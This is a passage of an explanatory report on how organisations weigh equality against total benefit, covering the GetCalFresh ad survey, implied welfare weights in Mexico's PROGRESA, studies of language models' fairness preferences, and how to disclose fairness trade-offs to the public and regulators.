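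Support also depended on the setting. In the survey, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans supported affirmative action in the workplace, far fewer than were willing to prioritise Spanish speakers in the ads. Respondents may have thought that affirmative action could affect them personally, or they may have reacted to the term itself. A weight from one survey question may therefore not apply to another decision, even if the trade-off has the same form.

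### One applicant or a whole plan

Respondents also had to choose, in a single case, between recruiting one Spanish-speaking applicant and recruiting several English-speaking ones (six in the high trade-off version, three in the low one). Majorities of both parties chose the English speakers in both versions, which seems to contradict their choices between whole plans.

The two questions measure different things. The single-case question measures the value of enrolling one more Spanish speaker, without specifying how many people from each group have already enrolled. For the many respondents who preferred an intermediate budget, that value seems to fall as Spanish speakers catch up.

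Alpha-fairness describes this pattern. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 2 would choose one Spanish speaker over six English speakers under the all-English budget, but would choose the six English speakers once Spanish speakers made up 15% of enrolments. The survey question did not specify which of these situations applied.

Asking respondents to choose between six English speakers and one Spanish speaker also causes a problem, because the published advertising results imply a trade-off of 2.9 English-speaking enrolments for each Spanish-speaking one. A respondent who valued a Spanish-speaking enrolment at four English-speaking ones could consistently favour more Spanish ads when comparing plans and still choose the six English speakers.

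An organisation that has to set a budget should rely on the comparisons of plans, because choosing between plans is the decision it faces. GetCalFresh relied on them when it changed its ad budget. A designer who trusted the single-case answers and took six as the real price would have spent the whole budget on English ads.

### Whose answers count, and how to combine them

Koenecke and colleagues lacked the resources to translate the survey into Spanish or to recruit people on food assistance specifically. Among respondents, past recipients and Hispanic Spanish speakers answered much like everyone else, and answers differed far more by political party. The researchers do not treat this as conclusive, and an English-language survey is bound to miss many of the people who would need a Spanish ad.

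The party gap may have more to do with the groups involved than with inequality itself. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants judged gambles over levels of life satisfaction. Of these participants, 87% were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives, and inequality aversion did not depend on politics. The gambles concerned life satisfaction in the abstract rather than particular language groups, which might explain the contrast with the GetCalFresh survey.

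In the same results, 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to risk. An analyst who set $\alpha$ by measuring people's aversion to risk would therefore set it too low for most people. The reason for using risk aversion is that the two aversions would be equal if choosing for society were like choosing without knowing which member of it one would be.

People also disagree within any group. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 136 people about how to allocate rides to court, their answers varied widely. If answers are given as ratios, their average can depend on which way round the ratios are written. Suppose one panel member says that equal approval rates are four times as important as profit, and another says that profit is four times as important as equal approval rates. The average of 4 and ¼ makes equal approval rates 2.125 times as important as profit. If the analyst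 writes the ratios the other way round, profit comes out as 2.125 times as important. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, is 1 either way.

Averaging weights may not produce a compromise either. Suppose half of a panel counts a Spanish-speaking enrolment as equal to one English-speaking enrolment and the other half counts it as equal to five. The average is 3, which is above 2.9, so the whole budget goes to Spanish ads, just as it would if only the second half had been asked.

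Voting on plans works better here. If the panel orders the plans by Spanish-speaking share, and each member likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite, the median favourite cannot lose a majority vote against any other plan. But the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each person. A panel could give extra votes to the people most affected, as WeBuildAI's approach allows, but someone would have to choose those weights too.

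Whether a majority favours efficiency can also depend on which plans people are offered. In the high trade-off version, 48% of Republicans had the most efficient plan as their favourite among all six, but 58% preferred it to the parity plan when they compared just those two.

### Working backwards from decisions

Implied weights are the welfare weights that would make an observed set of decisions the best choice. A single decision usually gives only an upper or lower limit on a weight. For example, before the study, about 7% of GetCalFresh's enrolments from Google ads were Spanish-speaking. If GetCalFresh was trying to maximise a weighted total, it must have valued a Spanish-speaking enrolment at less than 2.9 times an English-speaking one.

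Several decisions together can narrow the range of possible weights, provided the analyst knows how much each person gains. Suppose a hypothetical aid programme ranks an indigenous household that would gain 3 units above a non-indigenous household that would gain 2. This ranking makes sense as long as a gain to an indigenous household counts for more than two thirds (0.67) as much as an equal gain to a non-indigenous one, so it need not reflect favouritism. The programme also ranks a non-indigenous household that would gain 4 units above an indigenous household that would gain 4.5, which makes sense only if the relative weight on indigenous households is below 0.89. Together, the decisions imply a weight between 0.67 and 0.89, which means the programme counts gains to indigenous households for less, even though the first decision favoured one.

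Björkegren and colleagues built a statistical method on this reasoning. They write the value of helping household $i$, from the policy's point of view, as

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\Bigl(a + \sum_j b_j\, \Delta v_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the programme's effect on outcome $j$, such as the household's consumption, and $b_j$ is the value the policy puts on that outcome. The term $a$ is the value of giving help regardless of its effects, and $w(x_i)$ is the welfare weight on a household with characteristics $x_i$.

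The analyst first estimates the effects, ideally from a randomised trial. The second step is to find the values of $w$, $a$ and $b$ that best explain the ranking. The model gives the chance that household $i$ comes ahead of everyone ranked below it as

$$\frac{e^{\Delta S_i}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta S_k}}$$

where the sum covers household $i$ and all those below. Multiplying these chances down the list gives the probability of the whole ranking, and the best weights are those that make it as large as possible.

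### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA, a Mexican programme begun in 1997, paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month (then about 20 dollars) if they sent their children to school and went to the doctor. It used a poverty score to rank the households in each poor community. The government randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000, so researchers can measure the effect of the payments by comparing the two groups.

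The analysis covers 7,767 households and three outcomes: consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days. The ranking clearly favoured indigenous households. With other characteristics held equal, being indigenous multiplied a household's priority in the model by about 1.8. But indigenous households also gained more consumption from the programme. Once Björkegren and colleagues accounted for this, the implied weight on indigenous households was 17.4% lower than on others, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2% to 22.5%. (These are differences in logarithms, so the central figure is strictly about 16%.)

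An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 11.7% and stated that the programme had assigned indigenous households a lower weight. The 2025 version says only that the weight may be lower. This caution is justified because the weight turns positive if the analysis measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or uses only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. It is also positive, by about 6%, for the revised poverty score that Mexico introduced in 2003. The safer conclusion is that the implied weight is much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest, which holds in most versions of the analysis.

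The method assumes that some facts about a household affect how much it gains but not how much weight the policy gives it. Without such facts, an analyst could not tell whether a programme prioritised a group because it gave the group more weight or because the group gained more. Björkegren and colleagues used the detailed age and sex make-up of each household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, because policymakers were unlikely to have weighted households by it. If that make-up also indicated a kind of need that the policy gave weight to, the estimates would be wrong.

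The main analysis also assumes that the three outcomes capture every effect given weight in the policy, that each household costs the same to help, and that any benefit to neighbours is the same whichever household is helped. The equal-cost assumption holds well, since nearly all the households qualified for almost the same maximum payment. The trial could not test the assumption about neighbours.

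Implied weights don't show what a program's designers intended. To find poor households, PROGRESA's designers classified households as poor or not by income, then built a score to predict that classification from other characteristics. They may also have had different beliefs about who would gain most. No one had to decide that an indigenous household should count for less. Auditing implied weights is still useful because it gives officials a figure that they must either defend or change.

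In the survey of Mexican residents, the median resident gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others. The residents' weights matched those implied by the programme more in direction than in size, though Björkegren and colleagues describe the two as broadly similar. For example, both favoured households whose head had not finished middle school. But the programme's ranking implied that a household with a more educated head counted for about half as much, while residents gave it only about 6% less weight.

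The method can also start from a set of weights and produce a ranking. With equal weights on every household, the programme would have favoured indigenous households even more. If only school attendance had counted, it would have favoured richer and smaller families. These rankings put very different households first, but expected average consumption differs by only about 2.5% between the best and worst of them.

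### How language models weigh equality against the total

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no setting for inequality aversion to look up, so researchers study a model's allocations to infer how it weighs equality.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models distribute tasks among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability, over 63 simulations of 50 tasks each. Giving more tasks to the most able recipients raised the return, meaning correct answers per unit of cost, but made the distribution less equal. The study's score is return multiplied by equality, which is measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal shares. The table compares the highest- and lowest-scoring models with three simple rules.

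| Allocator | Equality | Return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: next task to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: tasks only to the best performers | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: tasks at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The table gives reason to doubt this, because a competent utilitarian would have achieved a much higher return. GPT-5-High's allocations were far more unequal than random allocation, but their return was only slightly better. The study attributes this to some models relying more on the ability ratings they received at the start than on the recipients' actual results, which is a mistake rather than a value judgment. Tasks for a language model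 are also a poor stand-in for human welfare.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to separate a model's values from its mistakes. It uses games in which the model and a partner receive tokens to infer the weights the model gives to the payoffs and to the size of the gap between them. The second weight divided by the first expresses the model's inequality aversion as an exchange rate, and a negative value means that the model prefers a larger gap.

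The form of the question affects language models at least as much as it affects people. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 fair-division problems that an earlier study had given to people, and ran each problem 100 times. In a small example from the paper, three items can be divided between two people so that each gets a value of 35 and one item is left over, or so that one gets 80 and the other 40. When the models had to work out the fairest division themselves, they rarely produced the most equal one unless it had some other attractive property, whereas people often chose it. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a list of divisions, they consistently chose the most equal one, perhaps because they could recognise an equal division more easily than they could find one.

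Newer models do not clearly match people's answers better than older ones. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would accept their own share of a divided treasure, using the same questions that 150 people had answered. The models gave the same answer as the corresponding person 55% to 67% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, agreed less often than a much smaller one. The models were less willing than people to accept shares that met only the weaker standards of fairness. They also almost never accepted a swap that would help someone else but leave them worse off, which people sometimes did. Because these questions are about a model's own share, they do not directly measure how it would weigh equality against the total as a planner.

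In medical cases, models lean towards equality. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, wrote 208 realistic cases in which two defensible options served different ethical values, and had 11 models choose between them. They picked the option that served justice 57% to 70% of the time. They mostly treated justice as equal distribution and gave little priority to the patients in greatest need. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models judged how far patients were responsible for their own condition much as people do, but did not use that judgement to decide who got scarce treatment. This pattern was stronger when the models reasoned for longer.

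In the task simulations, when Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to a single sentence of explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising models a reward for equal distributions, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return.

Zhao and colleagues found that the models' choices also depended on who the case said was making the decision. Models favoured justice when it was a committee, but moved towards the patient's benefit when it was clinicians and towards the patient's own wishes when it was the patient. A hospital using such a model could therefore change how it weighs equality against benefit by changing a few words in the prompt, possibly without noticing.

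## Ways to state the weighting to people who are not experts

An organisation can publish the weighting it has chosen, or the one its past decisions imply, but the number means little to anyone who doesn't know the formula behind it. The λ of 0.004 that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used for rides to court meant giving up four appearances per 1,000 clients for each dollar off the spending gap, but only because their simplest formula counts an appearance as 1. In their richer formula, a ride counts as 1 and an appearance counts as a constant that the policymaker picks. If that constant were 10, the same λ would mean giving up 0.4 appearances per 1,000 clients for the same reduction.

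Inequality aversion α has a similar problem, since its effect depends on the baseline from which the analyst measures benefits. Even a percentage can fit very different plans. GetCalFresh could report that Spanish speakers make up 23% of its enrolments whether it enrolled 31 people a day with its full advertising budget or 16 with half of it. The full-budget plan can also be described in three accurate ways that would each leave a reader with a different impression. Compared with spending the whole budget on English ads, it cuts total enrolments by a fifth, cuts English-speaking enrolments by a third, and more than doubles Spanish-speaking enrolments.

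### What a disclosure has to contain

To judge a choice, people need to know what the alternatives were. *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, by Harrison, Hanson and Ur, illustrates this with the risk tool COMPAS. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it as about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but the company's report did not describe any other model it could have used. Harrison and colleagues sketch one with equal false positive rates and unequal accuracy, but it is hypothetical, because the public does not know which models Northpointe compared. Outsiders could check the company's claim about accuracy, but could not assess its decision to equalise accuracy instead of something else.

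| A disclosure should state | Without it, readers cannot tell |
|---|---|
| The goals counted | Whether "benefit" means accuracy, the bank's profit or the borrowers' welfare |
| The groups compared | Whether anyone checked the effect on people like them |
| The option chosen, as outcomes | What the system will do |
| The options rejected | Whether a better one was available |
| What each option costs, and for whom | Whether one group's loss helped anybody else |
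| Who decided, and why | Whom to challenge, and on what grounds |
| How certain the estimates are | Whether the options really differ |

The choice of groups is easy to overlook. Harrison and colleagues point out that a team has already decided race is what matters if it checks a model for race but not for income or disability. Koenecke and colleagues compared only English and Spanish speakers, although GetCalFresh also offers its application form in Chinese. They note that few people apply in Chinese.

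*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that simply calling a system "fair" can hide all of these decisions. It recommends telling the public how the designers resolved conflicts between kinds of fairness, and using mathematics only where it conveys something essential. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) reports that people generally judge public programmes by intuition, without explicitly weighing trade-offs, and that the way information is presented to them is likely to affect how well they judge.

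### One choice in five forms

An organisation can state the same weighting in several ways. The table does this for a GetCalFresh plan at the 23% benchmark.

| Form | The plan in that form |
|---|---|
| Numerical weight | A penalty of more than 0.52 enrolments a day for each percentage point between the Spanish-speaking share and 23% |
| Exchange rate | 2.9 English-speaking enrolments given up for each Spanish-speaking enrolment gained |
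| Menu of outcomes | 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers a day, or 30 and 5, or 24 and 7 (chosen), or 7 and 13 |
| Chart or slider | A curve of total enrolments against the Spanish-speaking share, with a mark at 23% |
| Example case | A woman searches in Spanish for food stamps, sees an ad and applies. Under the all-English plan she would have seen no ad |

Engineers and auditors need the numerical weight to reproduce the decisions, but other readers can't learn anything about outcomes from it. Even an expert can't tell from the weight how much GetCalFresh would give up for parity, because weights of 0.6 and 6 lead to the same plan here. People who compare weights across systems can also be misled if they don't notice that the units differ.

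An exchange rate puts the trade-off into units that people can picture, but they may mistake it for a judgement of worth. In San Diego, 2.9 other enrolments are lost for each extra Spanish-speaking enrolment. This does not mean that GetCalFresh considers one applicant as valuable as three others. The rate also does not show how far the organisation went, since in this example it is the same at every point between the all-English and all-Spanish plans. The figure also depends on what is counted. Total enrolment falls by 1.9 for each Spanish-speaking enrolment gained, because the person gained partly offsets the 2.9 lost.

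When the trade-off rate changes from step to step, an organisation can report the rate that suits it. In the lending example with three kinds of weaker applicants, a bank that narrows the approval gap from 30 points to 10 gives up 2.5 of its profit of 35. It can truthfully report the lost profit as 0.125 per point on average, 0.20 for the last point it closed or 0.50 for the next one. A bank that wanted to justify stopping there would quote 0.50, while a campaigner who wanted a smaller gap would quote 0.125. Publishing both 0.20 and 0.50 would be more informative, because the bank's implied weight lies between them.

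A menu of outcomes needs the least explanation. Readers can see who gains and who loses, and can disagree with the choice without learning a formula. However, they see only the options they are shown, and Harrison and colleagues warn that an organisation could pick bad models to display beside the one it chose. GetCalFresh's plan brings in 11 more people a day than the all-Spanish plan but 8 fewer than the all-English plan, so how efficient it looks depends on which plan is shown beside it. A menu should therefore include the option with the largest total and the nearest realistic options on either side of the chosen one. The time unit also affects how large a difference seems, since 8 fewer enrolments a day is about 2,900 a year.

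A menu can also leave out choices that affect how much fairness costs. The plans above all use Google's "Maximize Conversions" bidding method, under which an enrolment through the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign. Koenecke and colleagues also tried "Target CPA", in which the advertiser sets a target price per enrolment, and the ratio was 1.4. Someone who saw only the "Maximize Conversions" plans would not know that the bidding method affected the cost of parity.

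A chart lets readers see the whole frontier, including the point where further fairness starts to reduce total welfare sharply. They may not see who loses if one axis shows only the total, and a thin line makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The choice of scale can also mislead. GetCalFresh's 31 enrolments look four fifths as high as the maximum of 39 on an axis that starts at zero, but only about a ninth as high on one that starts at 30. Charts also get crowded quickly. Harrison and colleagues drew the two COMPAS options for two racial groups and two measures, which gave readers eight numbers to follow even with false negatives left out.

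Trust is not a good test of a chart either, since *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood visualisations of biased models, the less they trusted them.

A slider lets people try other settings, but it should adjust an outcome, such as the share of the budget spent on Spanish ads. If it adjusted λ instead, most changes would not affect GetCalFresh's plan. People may also think they control the setting when the organisation has already fixed it, so the slider should mark the organisation's current setting.

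Few existing tools explain the weighting to non-experts. Harrison and colleagues describe Google's What-If Tool, which helps data scientists explore models but is not meant for non-experts, and Aequitas, whose reports are easier to read but cover only one model at a time. More recently, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on automated model-building tools for hiring, finds that existing platforms generally lack user-friendly explanations of fairness.

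Example cases make the stakes vivid but don't show how common each case is. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) shows how an explanation of one decision can wrongly suggest discrimination or fail to reveal it. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have decided differently had she been of another race, she may suspect discrimination, although the bank may be using race to equalise error rates. If a model instead uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, the explanation will not mention race, even when the effect is discriminatory.

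The GetCalFresh case in the table has a further bias, because the woman who gains is easy to picture. The English speakers who lose out under the plan never see an ad and don't know they missed one. A fairer presentation would describe one person from each side and give the number of people in each position.

A case can also include the reason for a design choice. Harrison and colleagues imagine an insurer telling a young man that his sex, age and birth month make him a high risk. The explanation is better if the insurer adds that it included birth month because doing so made the model equally accurate for men and women.

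For most readers, a short menu of outcomes is the best starting point, and the other forms can fill in what it leaves out.

### A sample notice

The notice below is invented. It uses the published advertising figures and an interpolated result for the chosen plan. Parentheses mark details that GetCalFresh would have to supply.

> We spend about $400 a day on Google ads that help people in San Diego apply for food assistance. Reaching Spanish speakers costs more, so reaching more of them means fewer applications in total. Our plan should bring in about 24 applications a day from English speakers and 7 from Spanish speakers. English ads alone would bring in about 36 from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. Spending a fifth of the budget on Spanish ads would bring in about 30 and 5, and spending all of it on them would bring in about 7 and 13. These application figures are estimates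 from a two-week test in 2020. We chose this plan because about 23% of adults in poverty here mainly speak Spanish. (Name, job title) approved it on (date), after a survey of 1,532 Americans. Full figures are available from (address), and objections can be sent there too.

The comments below follow the same numbering.

1. This gives the goal and the budget. The budget belongs here because a larger one could pay for more Spanish ads without cutting English ones. The notice says "applications" because the study counted submitted forms, whether or not the applicants went on to receive assistance. If officials approved a smaller share of applications from one group, the exchange rate in people helped would differ from 2.9.
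2. The reader learns about the conflict before seeing any figures. The notice doesn't explain why Spanish speakers cost more to reach, because Koenecke and colleagues could not confirm a reason. They suggest that fewer people may be searching in Spanish.
3. The chosen option appears as numbers of people in each group. A reader can work out the total and the share from these, but could not work out the group figures from either one alone.
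4. These are the rejected options. The plan with 30 and 5 matters most, because with only the two extremes for comparison, 24 and 7 would look like the obvious middle. The line saves words by leaving out the group names, and a small table would be clearer.
5. This is the reason, and people can dispute it. Koenecke and colleagues asked respondents to choose between two opposing views. One was that it is wrong to favour people for their language and fairer to get the most applications, and the other was that a fair result is close to 23%. Adding the first view to the notice would make it clear that GetCalFresh had made a moral choice.
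6. Someone has to answer for the decision, though the study doesn't name that person. The line mentions the survey without claiming that the public endorsed the plan, because respondents disagreed about how many enrolments to give up.
7. This is the weakest line, because it gives no range. The study doesn't publish one for these figures. If the researchers scaled each campaign's results in proportion to its budget, and applications arrived independently of one another, a 95% range would be about 22 to 26 for the English speakers and 6 to 9 for the Spanish speakers. Changes in the advertising market since 2020 could matter more than either.
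8. Readers get a way to see the details and a way to object.

### What organisations owe the public

The sample notice explains a policy and says nothing about any individual decision. Loi and colleagues defend this focus under the name "design publicity". They argue that people need enough information to judge, from an impartial standpoint, whether an organisation is justified in using a system. It therefore has to publish:

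- the goals it built the system to pursue (value transparency)
- how it turned those goals into something measurable (translation transparency)
- how well the system achieves them (performance transparency)
- proof that it applies the same rule to everyone (consistency transparency)

The main example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. They want security, fairness and little disruption for fans. To turn these goals into a system, the vendor treats letting in a terrorist as exactly as bad as turning away an innocent fan, so it trains the system for overall accuracy. It defines fairness as equal false positive and false negative rates across race and gender groups. It then publishes the error rates and the conditions in which the system works best.

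One objection to publishing a weighting is that it presents a contested moral choice as a technical setting, as the sentence "We trained the system to maximise accuracy" does. But once the vendor explains the assumption behind that sentence, a security expert can reply that letting in a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. Loi and colleagues want disclosures to provoke such replies so that designers can revise their choices, but they do not expect a disclosure to settle the matter.

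A published weighting means little if staff can suspend it. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but makes an exception for the head physician's son. They suggest that software can prove it followed the same rule every time, even if the rule is secret or too complex to understand. An organisation that retrains its model should also announce the change, since the same applicant might then get a different decision.

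Design publicity is less explicit about rejected options. Loi and colleagues say performance figures show how much of each value an organisation has sacrificed. But a sacrifice is a loss compared with some alternative, so readers also need the comparison Harrison and colleagues call for.

A related proposal, value-based transparency, covers the whole decision process, including the staff who act on a model's output and the ways people can appeal. The organisation lists the values it considered and states how it defines and measures each one and how well the system performs on those measures. It also explains any conflicts between values and how it resolved them, and a weighting belongs in that explanation.

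For a system that detects benefit fraud, fairness might mean spreading false accusations evenly. The organisation would then report false positive rates for the model and for the final decisions by staff. It would also report how many mistakes people got corrected and how much harm the accusations did in the meantime.

This approach responds to a weakness in public registers of algorithms, which often describe what the developers did but not how well it worked. In April 2024, Amsterdam's register had an entry for a model that estimated the risk of illegal holiday rentals. According to the entry, the developers had guarded against overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold for new cases), added a tool to explain the model's scores and trained staff not to rely on it too much. They also planned to investigate bias with a standard toolkit.

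The passage on performance gave no accuracy figure, so it could have described a model that was right 60% of the time or 99% of the time. The passage on bias did not name the fairness metric the city would use. Because the metrics conflict, a reader could not tell what the city was trying to equalise or how much it would give up to do so.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed model cards, short documents that describe a trained model in a standard way, including its intended use, its training data and its performance for different groups. If every developer published them, a buyer could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. The cards give more attention to results than to the options a developer rejected. Those options have no standard heading of their own, although "ethical considerations" could include them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes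 a concern that the cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model.

An organisation can serve both audiences with a layered notice. The first layer is a public summary like the one above. The second contains the full list of options, the definitions of the groups, the margins of error and a model card. The third contains the formula, the weights and the test results, for specialists.

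Layering lets an organisation put awkward facts in a layer that few people will read. For example, GetCalFresh could report the doubling of Spanish-speaking enrolments in the summary and the loss of 12 English-speaking enrolments a day only in an appendix. Each group's gains and losses should therefore appear in the first layer.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations often keep decision criteria secret on the grounds that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that this danger is rarer than organisations claim. They define gaming as strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a favourable decision than they are, and argue that a disclosure seriously increases it only under four conditions:

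1. The system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision maker wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing those features is worth the effort.
4. The change improves a person's score without making the person more eligible.

If an applicant learns that payment history matters and starts paying bills on time, the fourth condition fails because the applicant has become a better risk.

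Disclosing the weighting itself will rarely meet the second condition, since applicants cannot change λ. An English speaker who reads the GetCalFresh notice learns nothing that would help them apply for food assistance. The risk is greater if a bank reveals that one group has a lower cut-off, because people might then claim to belong to that group. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2023 paper by Estornell and colleagues, which found that some people misrepresent such traits to exploit fairness adjustments. A bank worried about this could publish approval and default rates for each group and give the exact cut-offs only to its regulator.

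Cofone and Strandburg's analysis is legal and economic, and it does not measure how often gaming happens. Their four conditions are most useful as a test for organisations that want secrecy. Such an organisation should have to say which feature people would change, how they would change it, and why the change would not make them more eligible.

The other common objection is that disclosure exposes trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy can encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying a product before its developer has recovered the investment. This reason does not apply when a public body builds its own system, and it is weak when a government commissions a custom system, because the contract price already covers development. It is strongest for off-the-shelf commercial products, but even their developers can publish error rates without revealing how the model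 works.

Disclosing the rejected options reveals somewhat more than disclosing error rates. If a bank published its profit at every cut-off, competitors would learn about its margins. It could report proportions instead, for example that narrowing the approval gap from 30 points to 10 reduces expected profit by about 7%.

### Separate disclosures for the public and the regulator

Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences, such as error rates to the public and code only to regulators, whereas many of these objections assume that an organisation must tell everyone everything or nothing. Every organisation would first publish its error rates for the whole population and for the main social groups, along with its data sources and what the system predicts. If the errors fell unevenly, the organisation would have to give a good justification or disclose more.

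Independent auditors could also see confidential details, and courts could see them under orders that restrict who else does. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly suggests that, for general-purpose systems, only auditors and agencies should see demographic data.

Equal error rates across groups do not prove that the weighting is acceptable, although unequal rates are a useful warning sign. A hospital that equalised its error rates by missing more cancers in the better-off group would pass a check that compared only those rates. The public therefore needs to see the rejected options as well as the error rates.

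Cofone and Strandburg also discuss high-level descriptions, such as a statement that a system applies fairness constraints, and acknowledge their serious limits. Such a statement gives almost no information about the weighting, because it would be true of a bank that capped the approval gap at 1 point and of one that capped it at 29. A November 2026 version of the article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), lists the system's objective among the things an organisation can disclose. The objective is the part of the design that contains a penalty weight or a welfare function.

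A sensible division would give the public the outcomes, the reasons and the name of whoever decided. The regulator would also get the formula, the weights and enough data to redraw the trade-off frontier. It could then check whether the organisation had left out better options, which a reader of the public notice cannot do, and whether the system in use matches the published choice.

This arrangement relies on whoever does the checking. Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors and agencies have interests of their own, so it matters who pays the auditors. They add that checking a system can require knowledge of both data science and the field in which the organisation uses it. An auditor of GetCalFresh's plan, for example, would need to understand online advertising auctions as well as food assistance.

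## What people understand and how disclosure affects their judgement

An organisation that publishes its weighting may hope for several effects on readers, and studies of disclosure often measure one effect but draw conclusions about another. The table separates four of these effects, using the sample notice about GetCalFresh's advertising.

| Outcome | What it would mean for a reader of the notice |
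|---|---|
| Understanding | She can work out that the plan brings in about 8 fewer applications a day than English ads alone |
| Trust | She believes the figures and expects GetCalFresh to follow the plan |
| Acceptance | She is willing for the plan to go ahead |
| Ability to contest | She can object, and a good objection can change the plan |

A reader may understand the plan and reject it, or accept it because she likes GetCalFresh, without having read the notice.

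### Applying a fairness rule

People need some understanding of what an organisation is trying to equalise before they can judge its weighting. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested this understanding with two online surveys of Americans in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. In the first, 147 participants each read about a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager, who had to follow demographic parity. The survey explained the rule in everyday words and did not mention algorithms.

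Participants then answered nine questions about the rule. One was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, so this question tested whether people noticed that parity can conflict with choosing the best candidates. Participants scored 6.2 out of 9 on average. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed throughout would have scored about 4.

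Each of the 349 people in the second survey saw one of four hiring rules, chosen at random and illustrated with pictures. The table shows how scores for the other three rules differed from scores for demographic parity, after adjusting for education.

| Rule | What the manager must equalise between men and women | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants who get offers | – |
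| Equal false positive rates | The share of unqualified applicants who get offers | 5 points lower |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates at once | 8 points lower |
| Equal false negative rates | The share of qualified applicants who get no offer | 11 points lower |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Several participants wrote that they did not see why a manager would turn down qualified people at all.

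The hardest rule to understand is equal opportunity stated in terms of who gets no offer. If 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women get no offer, then 80% of each get one. An organisation could therefore say that qualified men and women have an equal chance of an offer. This may be easier to follow, but Saha and colleagues did not test that wording.

The ranking of the rules is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers dropped questions that measured understanding poorly, and did so separately for each rule, so scores for equal false negative rates come from four questions and those for equalised odds from eight. The average score across all the rules was 53%, which is not far above guessing if most of the remaining questions had two answers. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. Graduates made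 up 43% of the sample but 29% of the population, so the public as a whole would probably do worse.

People who understood the fairness rules better tended to like them less. In the first survey, participants who criticised demographic parity scored 7.0 on average for comprehension, against 5.5 for those who approved of it. The second survey found the same pattern, but the correlation was only 0.11. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may also see what it sacrifices. They also worry that the people least able to understand an unfair system may be the least likely to protest. Education could explain part of the link, since graduates may be better at the questions and more critical of rules in general. Even if a survey found that most customers approve of a bank's fairness rule, they might not know what it does.

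### Seeing a trade-off on screen

A fairness rule specifies what to equalise but not how much to give up for it. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents an interface that shows this trade-off for models that use COMPAS records to predict which defendants will reoffend. The user moves along a curve of possible models and sees how the number of wrong predictions changes as the disparity between groups shrinks. Disparity is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the number of false positives and the other in the number of false negatives. At one cut-off, reducing the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised the number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three more errors for each unit of disparity removed.

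The researchers tested the interface on 286 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rather than on the designers mentioned in the paper's title. They also interviewed six experts on criminal justice. The online participants used a version with coloured dots, used a version that gave the same figures in sentences, or answered the questions without an interface.

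| | Correct answers about trade-offs |
|---|---|
| No interface | 37% |
| Dots | 56% |
| Text | 66% |

The interactive chart and the sentences with numbers both clearly helped, and the difference between them could be chance. The sentences were at least good enough here, which is encouraging for an organisation that can't afford an interactive chart. The evidence is limited, though, because only two questions dealt with trade-offs. The comparison group also got no explanation of trade-offs, so the experiment shows that the interface was better than nothing, but a short written notice might have done as well. All six experts answered the questions correctly.

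The interface did not make people feel they understood the trade-offs better. Participants who had used it rated their understanding at about 5.5 on average, compared with 5.3 for those who had not seen it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence and scores were correlated in the first survey by Saha and colleagues but not in the second. An organisation testing a draft notice may therefore learn very little by asking readers "Was this clear?" It would do better to ask them what happens to the total if the gap narrows.

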